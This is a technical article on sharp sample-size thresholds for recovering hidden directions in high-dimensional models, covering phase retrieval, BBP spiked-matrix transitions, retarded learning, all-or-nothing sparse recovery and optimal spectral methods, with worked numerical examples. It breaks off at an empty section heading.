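# Sharp sample-size thresholds for learning hidden representations in high-dimensional models

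## What it means for a hidden representation to become learnable

In the theory of high-dimensional learning, a sample-size threshold is the number of training examples below which a learner recovers nothing of a structure hidden in its data, and above which it recovers a definite part. Physicists studying neural networks described such thresholds in the 1990s, and statisticians later proved several of them. Most of the proofs concern simple mathematical models, but they are relevant to neural networks because a network also has to find features, which are unknown functions or directions of the input on which the data or the labels depend. A set of features is a representation. Networks sometimes seem to acquire features abruptly, and a threshold is one possible explanation, though a curve that merely looks abrupt is weak evidence for it.

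The simplest setting has one hidden direction. Each of n examples has an input x, a list of d numbers, which in the standard model are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1. The label y depends on x only through the projection z = w·x, the input's position along an unknown direction w of length 1. In phase retrieval, a problem that arises in X-ray crystallography and astronomy, the label is z², so the sign of z is lost. A second version of the problem has no labels. Instead, the inputs have an unusual distribution along w, such as a larger variance or two clusters, and look like Gaussian noise in every direction perpendicular to w.

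The learner outputs an estimated direction, which is scored by its overlap with w, the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them. An overlap of 1 is perfect recovery, while a random guess has an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.03 when d = 1000. Because the overlap of a random guess shrinks as d grows, weak recovery is defined as an overlap that stays above some fixed positive number as d grows. *Fundamental Limits of Weak Recovery with Applications to Phase Retrieval* (Mondelli and Montanari, 2017) uses this definition in the high-dimensional limit, where n and d both go to infinity while their ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Exact thresholds exist only in this limit. The information-theoretic threshold is the value of α below which no estimator achieves weak recovery, however long it runs. Known efficient algorithms may need more data, and the algorithmic threshold is the value of α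 at which they begin to succeed.

### A linear signal rises smoothly

Consider the crudest estimator there is. Multiply each input by its label and average the products over the n examples. Scale the labels so that y² averages 1, and write ρ for the average of y times z. This ρ is the signal strength; it equals 1 when the label is the projection itself, and noise or a nonlinearity lowers it. Along w, the averaged products settle at ρ. In each of the other d − 1 directions the label has nothing to do with the input, so the products average towards zero and miss it by a random amount of about 1/√n. Each miss is tiny, but there are nearly d of them at right angles to one another, and by Pythagoras their combined squared length is about d/n. The squared overlap is the signal's share of the total:

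overlap² = ρ² / (ρ² + d/n)

*Optimal Combination of Linear and Spectral Estimators for Generalized Linear Models* (Mondelli, Thrampoulidis and Venkataramanan, 2020) proves this formula in the high-dimensional limit for a general relation between the projection and the label.

For ρ = 0.5 and d = 1000, the squared overlap is about 0.09 at n = 400, 0.5 at n = 4000 and 0.91 at n = 40,000. The signal becomes longer than the noise once n passes d/ρ² = 4000, but the squared overlap has no kink or jump there. In the limit, it is above zero for every α > 0, so a linear signal has no weak-recovery threshold.

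The same formula gives a logistic curve when plotted against the logarithm of n, the standard S-shape that people fit to sudden improvements. The curve rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as n increases 81-fold, but this rise would look like a step on an axis that runs from a hundred examples to a hundred million. Physicists call such a smooth change a crossover. It stays rounded however large the system becomes, unlike a true phase transition, where the limiting curve has a sharp bend or a jump.

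### Symmetry removes the linear signal

Mondelli and colleagues note that the averaging estimator fails at every α in phase retrieval. An input x and its mirror image −x are equally likely and have the same label, so their contributions to the average cancel and ρ = 0. The directions w and −w fit any data set equally well, and no linear function of the inputs can distinguish between them.

Hermite polynomials separate the signal by degree. After the constant 1, the first three are He₁(z) = z, He₂(z) = z² − 1 and He₃(z) = z³ − 3z. When z is a standard Gaussian variable, the product of any two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero. The link function g, which turns the projection into the label, therefore splits into one piece for each degree, and the coefficient that measures the piece of degree j is the average of g(z)·Heⱼ(z). The degree-1 coefficient is the linear signal from the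 averaging example. The squared projection, z² = 1 + He₂(z), has a piece of degree 2 but none of degree 1. An even function, one with g(z) = g(−z), has only pieces of even degree.

A missing degree-1 component is not enough on its own to create a threshold. If the label is He₃(z) = z³ − 3z, its correlation with z is zero and plain averaging fails. However, the label exceeds 2 only when z does, and falls below −2 only when z does. A learner can therefore discard every example whose label lies between −2 and 2, replace the remaining labels with their signs, and average as before. About 5% of the examples survive, and they carry a strong linear signal. Troiani, Dandi and colleagues (2024) derive the general rule for a single direction in *Fundamental computational limits of weak learnability in high-dimensional multi-index models*. Some transformation of the label restores a linear signal unless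 the link function is even, in which case the learner has to look for structure in the second or higher moments of the data.

The usual tool for second moments is the sample covariance matrix, the average of the d × d matrix xxᵀ over the examples. An eigenvector of this matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the stretching factor, which equals the sample variance along that direction. The top eigenvector is therefore the direction in which the sample varies most. Its sign is arbitrary, which suits a problem where w and −w are interchangeable. When there are labels, a spectral method weights each xxᵀ by some function of y and takes the top eigenvector of the weighted average. Noise spreads out the sample eigenvalues even if the true variance is 1 in every direction. In the high-dimensional limit, they spread between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², so with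 four examples per dimension they run from 0.25 to 2.25. Random-matrix theorists call this spread of eigenvalues the bulk, and the eigenvalue of a hidden direction can separate from it only if the signal is strong enough.

For real-valued phase retrieval with vanishing noise, Mondelli and Montanari prove a sharp threshold at α = 1/2, below which no estimator achieves weak recovery and above which a spectral method does. *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning* (Loureiro, 2024) explains this threshold using approximate message passing, an estimator that refines its guess in rounds. While the overlap is small, each round multiplies the squared overlap by about 2α, so the starting guess's chance overlap shrinks toward zero if α is below 1/2 and grows if α is above 1/2. A linear signal doesn't need this repeated growth, because the first round produces a positive overlap from any starting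 point.

### Continuous and discontinuous transitions

*Optimal Spectral Transitions in High-Dimensional Multi-Index Models* (2025) gives an explicit formula for the squared overlap achieved by one spectral method. For phase retrieval, it is (α − 1/2)/(α + 2) above α = 1/2 and zero below. The transition is continuous, so the squared overlap rises from zero without a jump, but its curve has a corner at the threshold. At α = 0.4, 4 and 40, the squared overlap is 0, 0.58 and 0.94, compared with 0.09, 0.5 and 0.91 in the linear example. It would be hard to tell from slightly noisy measurements at these three ratios alone which problem has a phase transition.

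In a discontinuous transition, the overlap jumps from zero or a low value to a high one. Buhot and Gordon, in *Phase transitions in optimal unsupervised learning*, found both kinds of transition in one small family of problems without labels. Their data are standard Gaussian in every direction except w, along which the points form two clusters of equal weight. If the mean along w is not zero, the overlap rises from α = 0 in proportion to √α, as the averaging formula predicts for small samples. If the clusters are symmetric about zero, the mean is zero and the direction cannot be learned until α reaches a critical value, an effect physicists named retarded learning.

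A learner that uses only v, the variance along w, finds nothing until α = 1/(1 − v)². Clusters centred at +1.1 and −1.1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, have v = 1.46, which gives a variance threshold of 4.73. Buhot and Gordon calculated that Bayesian learning, which uses the full shape of the distribution, jumps from an overlap of zero to 0.9 at α = 4.07, below that threshold. If the centres are at ±1.2 instead, the variance threshold drops to 2.10. The overlap starts to grow continuously there, and a separate jump follows at 2.52, when the cluster structure itself becomes detectable. If v is exactly 1, the variance carries no information and only a jump is possible.

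These numbers rest on the replica method, a non-rigorous calculation technique from statistical physics. In *Retarded Learning*, Herschkowitz and Opper derived exact upper and lower bounds on the critical amount of data, and linked transitions of this type to symmetries that break as examples accumulate. They also claimed that the critical amount depends only on the variance along the hidden direction. *Rigorous Bounds to Retarded Learning* disputes this claim for strongly clustered data. In that case, the bounds imply that learning becomes possible with less data than the variance alone would predict, through a discontinuous transition. Both papers agree that a threshold exists for symmetric data.

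The continuous transition requires exact symmetry. In *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors*, adding a small bias of 0.1 to an otherwise symmetric distribution removes the transition. The overlap then rises smoothly from α = 0, although the bias makes almost no difference far above the old threshold. Real data are rarely exactly symmetric. A feature that a network learns from natural data will often have a weak linear trace, in which case theory predicts a steep but smooth rise in overlap near the idealized threshold.

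### How to tell a transition at finite size

Thresholds are sharp only in the limit of infinite d. At any finite d, accidental overlap of order 1/√d raises the flat part of the curve, and fluctuations between samples blur the corner or jump. The limiting theory can still be a good guide at moderate sizes. Troiani and colleagues tested their theory by comparing the average of 72 runs of approximate message passing at d = 500 with the predicted curve.

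A rounded transition differs from a crossover in how the curve changes with size. In the linear example, the squared overlap as a function of α is the same at d = 1000 and d = 100,000, except that fluctuations are smaller at the larger size. In phase retrieval, the corner at α = 1/2 gets sharper as d grows. *Do Hopfield Networks Dream of Stored Patterns?* (2026) applies this test to networks that store and retrieve patterns. The drop from successful retrieval to noise steepens steadily as the network grows, which supports interpreting it as a transition rather than a crossover.

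Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) set out a stricter sequence of checks in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*. They consider a sigmoid fitted to one steep curve at one size far from sufficient. First, the curve must steepen as size increases. Second, if there is a transition, curves of the Binder cumulant for different sizes should cross at a common point. The Binder cumulant is a ratio of the fourth moment to the squared second moment of the measured quantity across repeated runs. Third, the peak in run-to-run fluctuations should keep growing with size, whereas in a crossover it would level off. A result can fail any of these checks, and most reports of sudden learning in large models include none of them, since they rest on a handful of sizes and often one training run per size.

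The test also requires choosing sensibly what to enlarge and what to plot on the horizontal axis. For the models here, that axis is n/d. Real inputs usually vary much more in some directions than in others, and in that case an effective dimension, smaller than the number of coordinates, must replace d.

### Samples, training time and model size

Learning can appear sudden when plotted against the number of samples, the training time, or the size of the model. The thresholds above are sample sizes, and they concern how much information about w the data contain and whether an efficient method can extract it.

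A learner can also improve suddenly during training while n stays fixed. In phase retrieval at α = 0.6, above the threshold, Loureiro's small-overlap rule multiplies the squared overlap by 1.2 per round, so a tenfold increase takes about 13 rounds. At α = 4 it takes just over one. Slightly above the threshold, the overlap therefore stays near zero for a long time before it rises, which physicists call critical slowing down. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, the sample count grows with training time because every step uses a fresh example or small batch, so the training curve alone doesn't show whether a plateau reflects missing data or a slow escape from the starting point.

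Work on grokking, the delayed generalization of networks that have already memorized their training set, shows how easily a threshold in the amount of training data can be confused with one in training time. Bi and colleagues vary the fraction of all possible examples in the training set and measure the network in its final state. *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) instead follows test accuracy over training and locates its transition at a particular epoch. Both enlarge the system by increasing the modulus of an arithmetic task, and both use the language of phase transitions, but a critical training fraction and a critical epoch are different quantities. Other settings of the training procedure can also have critical values, such as the optimizer's step size in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026).

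Model size affects which functions a network can represent and how easily training finds them. The best-known abrupt effect of model size is double descent, which Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) demonstrate in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* by fitting polynomials to noisy data. As they add parameters, the test error falls, rises to a peak where the number of parameters equals the number of samples, and then falls again. At the peak, the model can first fit its training data exactly, including the noise. The peak involves no hidden direction, and it moves if the number of samples changes.

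## Spiked matrices: when a hidden direction separates from noise

The simplest setting where a hidden direction w has a sample-size threshold uses unlabeled data. In the spiked covariance model, each example is a Gaussian vector with d coordinates. Its variance is 1 + s along w and 1 in every perpendicular direction, so its covariance matrix is the identity plus a "spike", s·wwᵀ, of strength s. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) builds each example by adding a random multiple of w, with variance s, to noise with variance 1 in every direction. The multiple is symmetric around zero, so the examples have mean zero, which gives no information about w.

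The usual estimator is the top eigenvector of the sample covariance matrix. Statisticians call this method principal component analysis, or PCA.

### An eigenvalue leaves the bulk

A weak spike changes almost nothing. The top eigenvalue stays at the edge of the noise bulk, (1 + 1/√α)², and the top eigenvector has an overlap with w that shrinks to zero as d grows. Once α exceeds 1/s², one eigenvalue detaches from the bulk and moves to (1 + s)(1 + 1/(αs)). The eigenvector of this outlier is correlated with w, and its squared overlap is

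overlap² = (1 − 1/(αs²)) / (1 + 1/(αs))

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved where the top eigenvalue goes on each side of the threshold. The change is now called the BBP transition, after their initials. One motivation was a set of 162 speech recordings in which a few sample eigenvalues were clearly separated from the rest. Their proof covers complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and they only conjectured that the critical value is the same for real data. Later proofs confirmed the conjecture. According to Dumitriu, Flynn and Wang (2026), in *BBP Phase Transition for a Doubly Sparse Deformed Model*, one of these proofs replaces the Gaussian assumption with a broad condition on fourth moments.

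For s = 0.5 and d = 1000, the threshold is n = 4000. The last column of this table gives the squared overlap for the linear signal from the previous section, with ρ = 0.5.

| n | Edge of the bulk | Outlier | Squared overlap, spike | Squared overlap, linear signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2.91 | none | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4000 | 2.25 | at the edge | 0 | 0.50 |
| 5000 | 2.09 | 2.10 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
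| 8000 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 16,000 | 1.56 | 1.69 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 40,000 | 1.34 | 1.58 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

At n = 4000, the linear learner is halfway to perfect recovery, while PCA recovers nothing. By n = 40,000, the two perform almost equally well.

The outlier eigenvalue is larger than the sample variance along w, which is close to its true value of 1.5. That value is below the edge of the bulk until n reaches about 19,800, so PCA would need about five times as much data if it could detect w only once w varied more than every noise direction. It succeeds earlier because the top eigenvector tilts away from w towards noise directions that happen to vary together with w in the sample. The tilt raises the variance along the eigenvector, to 1.88 at n = 8000, but reduces its overlap with w.

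*Mathematics of Data Science* illustrates the transition with single random draws at d = 500 and n = 1000, where the critical strength is 1/√2, or about 0.71. A spike of strength 1.5 produces a visible outlier eigenvalue, with a theoretical value of 3.33, well above the true variance of 2.5 along the spike. With a spike of strength 0.5, no eigenvalue separates from the bulk.

### Where the threshold comes from

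The mechanism is easier to follow in the spiked Wigner model, where the learner sees one symmetric d × d matrix, H + θ·wwᵀ. Here θ is the signal strength, and H is a noise matrix whose entries have variance 1/d and are independent apart from the symmetry. The eigenvalues of H fill a semicircular bulk between −2 and 2.

Suppose u is an eigenvector of the full matrix, with an eigenvalue z above the bulk. Then (z − H)u = θ(w·u)w. Solving for u and taking the dot product of both sides with w gives 1 = θ·wᵀ(z − H)⁻¹w. The hidden direction has no special relation to the eigenvectors of the noise, so the factor multiplying θ is close to a plain average of 1/(z − λ) over the noise eigenvalues λ. Call this average m(z). An outlier exists if some z above the bulk satisfies

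m(z) = 1/θ

The average m(z) is largest at the edge of the bulk, where the denominators are smallest, and it decreases as z moves away. For the semicircle it equals 1 at the edge, so the equation has a solution only if θ is greater than 1. Since the semicircle also obeys m + 1/m = z, the outlier lies at θ + 1/θ.

Requiring u to have length 1 gives the squared overlap, −1/(θ²m′(z)), where m′ is the slope of m. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) gives both equations for a general noise matrix. For the semicircle, the squared overlap is 1 − 1/θ². It starts from zero at θ = 1 because m is infinitely steep at the semicircle's edge. A signal of strength θ = 1.5 gives an outlier at 2.17 and a squared overlap of 0.56.

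The Wigner model has no sample size, but its threshold in signal strength can be converted into one. Averaging four independent noisy copies of the matrix halves the noise and so doubles θ, so a signal with θ below 1 needs more than 1/θ² copies to cross the threshold. When s is small and there are many examples per dimension, the covariance model's overlap formula reduces to the Wigner formula with θ² = αs².

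### Retarded learning

Bocchi and colleagues trace the effect back to work by Edwards and Jones on disordered magnets in 1976, and to a 1994 paper by Watkin and Nadal on unsupervised learning. Physicists called it retarded learning and studied how well the best possible learner could do, whereas the random-matrix results describe one particular eigenvector. In the spiked covariance model, a learner who knows nothing about w beforehand cannot do better than the top eigenvector, because Buhot and Gordon's general formula for the optimal overlap reduces to the PCA formula above when the distribution along w is a single Gaussian of variance 1 + s.

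In *Retarded Learning*, Herschkowitz and Opper proved bounds on a different measure of success, the number of extra bits needed to compress the data when w is unknown. Below the threshold, to leading order in d, even the ideal Bayesian learner needs as many extra bits as one that assumes no hidden direction exists. They also simulated a learner that uses only the single most probable direction, with d = 100 and a variance of 0.5 along w. The threshold there is α = 4, but until α reached about 7.5, this learner predicted new examples worse than one that assumed no structure.

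In their example, the data vary less along w than in other directions, which corresponds to s = −0.5. The threshold 1/s² doesn't depend on the sign of s, but above it the overlap grows faster when s is negative. At α = 8 the formula gives a squared overlap of 0.67 for s = −0.5, compared with 0.40 for s = +0.5. *Unsupervised learning of binary vectors* also reports that the axis of a cloud of points is learned faster when the cloud is flattened along it than when it is stretched.

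That paper studies whether it helps to know that every coordinate of the hidden direction has the same size and only the signs are unknown. Its signal parameter A is the reduction in variance, so the variance along the direction is 1 − A. At first the extra knowledge makes no difference, and the overlap starts to grow continuously at α = 1/A², as it does for an arbitrary direction. The entropy calculation shows that before this threshold, each example narrows down the possible directions as much as it can, even though the overlap remains at zero. New examples begin to repeat information from earlier ones only after the threshold.

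When A is large, restricting the direction to discrete values makes the overlap jump, which doesn't happen for the same Gaussian data with an unrestricted direction. For A between about 0.773 and 0.808, the overlap first grows continuously as α increases, then jumps. At A = 0.78, it starts to grow at α = 1.643 and jumps at 1.704. Above A ≈ 0.808, the jump replaces the continuous transition. At A = 0.85, the overlap jumps at α = 1.27, before it would have started to grow continuously at 1.38.

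This last result conflicts with Herschkowitz and Opper, who state that learning is also impossible below 1/A² for binary directions. At 1/A², an overlap of zero becomes unstable to small changes, but the overlap can jump to a distant solution below that value. Their claim about clustered data had the same weakness.

### Dense and sparse directions

PCA uses no knowledge of w, so its threshold may differ from the information-theoretic one. Li (2025), in *The Algorithmic Phase Transition in Correlated Spiked Models*, summarizes when the two agree. If the coordinates of w are independent Gaussians or random signs of equal size, no estimator achieves weak recovery below the BBP threshold. Both cases are dense, meaning that every coordinate carries a similar share of the signal. The result on weak recovery concerns directions of added variance, whereas the jump at A = 0.85 needs a direction of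 greatly reduced variance.

If w is known to be sparse, with only a small fraction of its coordinates nonzero, the information-theoretic threshold can fall below the BBP threshold. An exhaustive search over sparse directions then succeeds where PCA fails, but its running time is exponential in d. Li also cites proofs that low-degree polynomials of the data fail below the BBP threshold under mild assumptions. These polynomials cover a large range of efficient algorithms, so the proofs are strong evidence for a statistical-to-computational gap, though they don't rule out every fast method.

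*On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2024) describes the resulting three phases for a sparse example. At low signal strength, recovery is impossible. At intermediate strength, it is possible but hard, because every known practical algorithm fails. At high strength, it is easy, and approximate message passing, which can use the sparsity of w, suddenly reaches the accuracy of the ideal Bayesian estimator. PCA begins to work at the same signal strength here, but with a lower overlap.

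The gap can be large, as in the planted clique problem, where someone hides a group of mutually connected vertices in a random graph in which each pair is connected with probability 1/2. With a million vertices, exhaustive search can detect a hidden group of about 40, while the best known fast algorithms need a group on the order of 1000. Dumitriu and colleagues describe this problem as a standard source of evidence that sparse PCA is hard.

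### All-or-nothing recovery

If the number of nonzero coordinates grows more slowly than d, recovery can become all-or-nothing. The error stays as high as it would be with no data until the sample size reaches a critical point, where it falls to zero.

Reeves, Xu and Zadik (2019), in *The All-or-Nothing Phenomenon in Sparse Linear Regression*, proved this for a label that is the sum of k unknown coordinates out of d, plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The critical sample size is

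n* = 2k·log(d/k) / log(1 + k/σ²)

The sample size n* is the information needed to pick out k of d coordinates, about k·log(d/k), divided by the most that one noisy label can provide, ½·log(1 + k/σ²). With d = 1,000,000, k = 100 and σ² = 100, these amounts are 921 and 0.35, so n* is about 2660.

This is a linear signal, which has no threshold when n grows in proportion to d. The two results are compatible because the jump occurs at a vanishing ratio, here α = 0.0027. Simple averaging has a squared overlap of about 0.001 at that point, and the overlap keeps rising smoothly over the next several million examples. The maximum-likelihood estimator, which compares all sets of k coordinates, has by then recovered the signal almost perfectly.

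Luneau, Macris and Barbier, in *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule*, extended the result to labels that depend on the projection through a nonlinear function. The critical sample size is again k·log(d/k) divided by the information in one label. A noiseless sign label carries at most log 2, or one bit, which gives about 1330 examples for the same d and k. With little noise, a rectified linear function (which sets negative values to zero) needs fewer examples than a linear one, but with more noise it needs more.

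The analysis also covers signals whose nonzero coordinates have several different magnitudes. For these signals, the error stays constant between critical sample sizes and drops at each one, where the learner recovers all the coordinates above some magnitude at once. The error drops in a single jump only if all the nonzero coordinates have the same magnitude.

*0−1 phase transitions in sparse spiked matrix estimation* (Barbier and Macris, 2019) reports the same behaviour in spiked matrices. Let p be the fraction of nonzero coordinates, all of equal size with random signs. For a weak spike, the critical point in the covariance model is at α = 4p·log(1/p)/s², which is 4p·log(1/p) times the PCA threshold. If p = 0.001 and there are four examples per dimension, PCA needs a spike strength above 0.5, whereas the information-theoretic threshold is near 0.08. The paper proves the formula for the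 information in the data, but locates the jump by a further calculation that it does not present as a full proof.

These theorems cover different ranges of sparsity. Luneau and colleagues require p to shrink slowly as d grows, while the linear result requires it to shrink fast. *It was "all" for "nothing"* (2021) closes the gap for certain sparse problems by showing that, if near-perfect recovery is possible above a suitable critical sample size, nothing is recoverable below it. It also lists group testing and sparse tensors among the problems with proven all-or-nothing transitions. All these results concern what any method could recover from the data, however slow, and a fast algorithm may need far more samples.

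### Uneven noise, sparse noise and paired data sets

In real measurements, the noise variance usually differs between entries. Ferreira and Metz (2026), in *BBP transition and the leading eigenvector of the spiked Wigner model*, gave each entry of the noise matrix its own variance, equal to the product of a random row factor and a random column factor. They derived exact equations for the critical signal strength. When the factors follow a truncated power law, the critical strength both rises and falls as the noise becomes more uneven, and uneven noise sometimes makes the signal easier to detect.

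Unlike in the standard model, noise may affect only some entries. Dumitriu and colleagues proved that the critical strength remains θ = 1 when both the noise and the hidden direction are sparse, provided that the number of noisy entries per row grows faster than log d and the number of nonzero coordinates in the direction grows without limit. When the noise is much sparser, a few rows with unusually many noisy entries can produce very large eigenvalues. Ferreira and Metz note that these eigenvalues can fill the gap in which an outlier would otherwise be visible.

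Li's own result covers two data sets with different but correlated hidden directions, such as measurements of the same objects by two instruments. If both spikes have strength s and the directions have correlation c, his condition for recovery simplifies to α > 1/(s²(1 + c²)) for each data set. With s = 0.5, d = 1000 and c = 0.8, each set needs about 2440 examples, compared with 4000 for one set alone. A correlation of 1 would lower this to 2000 each, or 4000 in total, the same as if the sets were pooled. The algorithm counts weighted cycles that alternate between the two matrices. Li suspects that standard methods for paired data, such as canonical correlation analysis, need more data than this threshold. He proved that low-degree polynomials cannot even detect the presence of the spikes below the threshold.

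### When the eigenvector jumps

In the ordinary BBP transition, the overlap grows from zero. Bocchi and colleagues showed that it can instead jump to a positive value, depending on how the eigenvalue density behaves at the edge of the noise bulk. Suppose the density vanishes like the distance to the edge raised to the power a − 1. The semicircle density vanishes like a square root, so a = 3/2. If a is greater than 2, eigenvalues near the edge are so rare that the slope m′ stays finite there, and the overlap −1/(θ²m′) is already positive when the outlier appears.

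Such an edge can arise when a sample covariance matrix gives its examples unequal random weights, provided that the largest weights are rare and there are few enough examples per dimension. Bocchi and colleagues simulated a case where the density of weights vanishes as the square of the distance to the maximum. By their equations, the edge then requires fewer examples than dimensions. With one example for every five dimensions, the squared overlap jumps from 0 to 0.8. They also note that in simple neural networks, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at random initialization has this weighted form. Adding more hidden units than the task needs can change this matrix's transition from continuous to discontinuous.

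Casaburi and Vivo (2026), in *Eigenvalue Crossings and Discontinuous BBP Transitions in Spiked Euclidean Random Matrices*, describe another way for the overlap to jump. Each entry of their noise matrix is a function of the positions of two random points, and the matrix has large eigenvalues even without a signal. A signal may therefore produce an informative eigenvector that ranks second or lower. As the signal strengthens, the eigenvalue of that eigenvector overtakes the largest noise eigenvalue, and the top eigenvector switches abruptly from a noise direction to the informative one. Very sparse noise matrices behave similarly. The jump arises partly from looking only at the top eigenvector, since someone who also inspected the second would have found the signal earlier. The same could happen in any data set with a strong nuisance direction.

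### How wide the transition is at finite d

At finite size, random variation in the largest eigenvalue blurs the threshold. Baik and colleagues calculated the width of the blurred region for complex data and conjectured the same scaling for real data. Measured in spike strength, the width shrinks as n^(−1/3). At s = 0.5 and n = 4000, their natural unit of width is 0.066, so the region extends roughly from s = 0.43 to s = 0.57. For a fixed strength of 0.5 and d = 1000, the region covers sample sizes from about 3100 to 5300. At the upper end, the limiting formula gives a squared overlap of only 0.18. An experiment at this size would therefore show a gradual change near the threshold instead of the sharp corner predicted by the theory.

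The outlier is also hard to see when it first appears. At n = 5000 it should lie 0.006 above the edge of the bulk, but the top noise eigenvalue typically varies by about 0.007 from sample to sample. By n = 8000 the separation has grown to 0.043, several times the random variation. Even if d and n both increase a thousandfold, the blurred region becomes only ten times narrower and still extends from about α = 3.9 to 4.1.

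For discontinuous transitions, Bocchi and colleagues found that the blurred region below the threshold has a width proportional to d^(−1/a). For a = 3 this is the same power as in the ordinary transition, but the overlap inside the region can already be large. The strength at which the signal emerges also varies considerably between samples. In their simulations, the average over 10,000 samples rises smoothly from well below the theoretical threshold, even though the limiting curve jumps.

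## Single-index models: thresholds proportional to the input dimension

PCA can find a hidden direction only if the inputs have an unusual distribution along it. In a single-index model, the inputs are standard Gaussian in every direction, so only the labels carry information about w. The label depends on the projection z = w·x through a link function g:

y = g(z) + noise

More generally, the label can be any random function of z, such as a coin flip whose bias depends on z. Statisticians call this wider class generalized linear models. The model is a perceptron if g is the sign function, a single rectified linear neuron if g sets negative values to zero, and phase retrieval if g(z) = z².

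### From labels to a spiked matrix

Suppose a learner in phase retrieval discards every example whose label is below 2. About 16% of the examples remain. Their inputs have variance 3.64 along w, because only inputs with large projections are kept, and still have variance 1 in directions perpendicular to w. This is a spike of strength s = 2.64, so PCA works once there are more than 1/s² = 0.14 remaining examples per dimension. Counting the discarded examples as well, the threshold is α = 0.91.

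A learner can do better with the full spectral method, which keeps every example and weights its matrix xxᵀ by a function T(y) of the label. Write E[·] for an average over all examples and E[· | y] for an average over examples with label y. The quantity that matters is

c(y) = E[z² − 1 | y]

which is the excess variance along w among examples with label y. Apart from sampling noise, the weighted average is a multiple of the identity plus a spike along w of strength E[T(y)·c(y)].

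The Wigner model from the previous section gives a quick estimate of how strong the spike must be. If the weights average to zero, sampling noise gives each off-diagonal entry a variance of E[T²]/n. A Wigner matrix with entries of that variance hides any spike weaker than √(E[T²]/α), so recovery requires α > E[T²]/(E[T·c])². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the right-hand side is smallest when T is proportional to c. The threshold is then

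1/α = E[(E[z² − 1 | y])²]

The estimate treats the noise as a Wigner matrix, which is accurate only when α is large, but the formula holds for every α. Mondelli and Montanari calculated the eigenvalues of the weighted matrix exactly. Once the matrix is rescaled, the weights enter their calculation through u = T/(1 − T) instead of T. The edge of the bulk fixes E[u²] at 1/α, and an outlier appears if E[u·c] exceeds 1/α, so the same Cauchy–Schwarz step gives the same threshold. This step also shows that no weight function works at or below the threshold.

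In noiseless real phase retrieval, the label is z², so c(y) = y − 1 and the right-hand side of the formula is the variance of z². The fourth moment of a standard Gaussian is 3, so the variance is 3 − 1 = 2 and the threshold is α = 1/2. In the complex version, w and x have complex coordinates and the label is |z|², which has an exponential distribution with variance 1. The threshold is α = 1, which makes sense because a complex direction has twice as many real unknowns as a real one.

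Approximate message passing (AMP) has the same threshold. Near zero overlap, each round multiplies the squared overlap by α·E[c(y)²]. For phase retrieval, Loureiro derives that this factor is 2α. Mondelli and Montanari proved that below the threshold, AMP loses even a small initial overlap. They suggest that the threshold may limit every polynomial-time algorithm, although nobody has proved this.

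### Why small labels get negative weights

The best u is proportional to c(y), and solving for T gives the optimal weight in complex phase retrieval:

T(y) = (y − 1) / (y + √α − 1)

In the real case, √(2α) replaces √α. Just above the threshold for the complex case, the weight is close to 1 − 1/y, so a label of 10 gets a weight of about 0.9 and a label of 0.1 gets a weight of about −9.

Earlier methods used non-negative weights and relied on the large labels. With the simplest choice, T(y) = y, one example with label y can create an eigenvalue of about y/α in the direction of its own input, because an input has a squared length of about d. The largest of n labels grows like log n, so at any fixed α these eigenvalues exceed the one that belongs to w once d is large enough. The first guarantee for this choice required n of order d·log³ d. Later work reduced this to d·log d, and then to a multiple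 of d by discarding the largest labels.

The optimal weight levels off at 1, which prevents any single large label from dominating. A small label means that x is nearly perpendicular to w, and a large negative weight pushes the top eigenvector away from x. A weight of zero would be enough to ignore an uninformative example, which counts against Mondelli and Montanari's suggestion that the method penalizes these examples because they are uninformative. Their analysis also implies that non-negative weights always leave a gap above the information-theoretic threshold, so large labels cannot make up for the loss of the negative weights.

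In simulations with d = 4096, the new method began to work very close to α = 1 for complex signals and α = 1/2 for real ones. A harder test used an 820 by 1280 pixel photograph of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, with measurements modelled on optical diffraction. Each pattern was simulated by multiplying every pixel by a random choice of 1, −1, i or −i, taking a Fourier transform and keeping only the intensities. This gives one measurement per pixel, so α is the number of patterns. The new method produced a good estimate at α = 4, while an earlier method that discards large labels needed α = 12 for a similar one. Weak recovery began at α = 3 for the new method and α = 6 for the earlier one.

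These measurements are far from Gaussian, yet the new method's accuracy followed the Gaussian theory closely at every α except 2. The earlier method's accuracy did not follow its own Gaussian prediction. Whether the theory applies to structured data therefore seems to depend on the algorithm as well as the data.

### Why no method works below 1/2

A better estimator could still succeed below 1/2, where spectral methods fail. To rule this out, Mondelli and Montanari used a second-moment argument, which compares the number of directions correlated with w against how well those directions explain the labels.

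Consider a candidate direction whose cosine with w is m. In high dimensions, such directions are rare, and their density falls with m roughly as (1 − m²)^(d/2). On the other hand, a correlated candidate explains the labels better than chance. Let f(m) be the average factor by which it raises the likelihood of one label. For noiseless real phase retrieval, f(m) = 1/(1 − m²). Over n examples the factors multiply, so the combined contribution of candidates at cosine m is about

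(1 − m²)^(d/2) · (1 − m²)^(−n) = (1 − m²)^(d/2 − n)

If n is less than d/2, this is exponentially small for every m away from zero. Correlated candidates are then too rare to matter, even after accounting for their better fit. The proof then shows that, to leading order, the labels have the same entropy as if they were independent of the inputs, and that earlier examples do not help predict the next label. If n exceeds d/2, the exponent changes sign and the argument no longer rules anything out. In the complex case the exponent is d − n, which gives a threshold of n/d = 1.

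The proof adds Gaussian noise of small variance σ² to the labels and takes σ² to zero after n and d have gone to infinity. With this noise, the spectral threshold in the complex case rises to about 1 + σ².

Weak recovery requires much less data than determining w completely. In the real case, identifying every possible signal uniquely up to sign requires about two measurements per dimension. The complex case requires about four.

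### Links with a linear component

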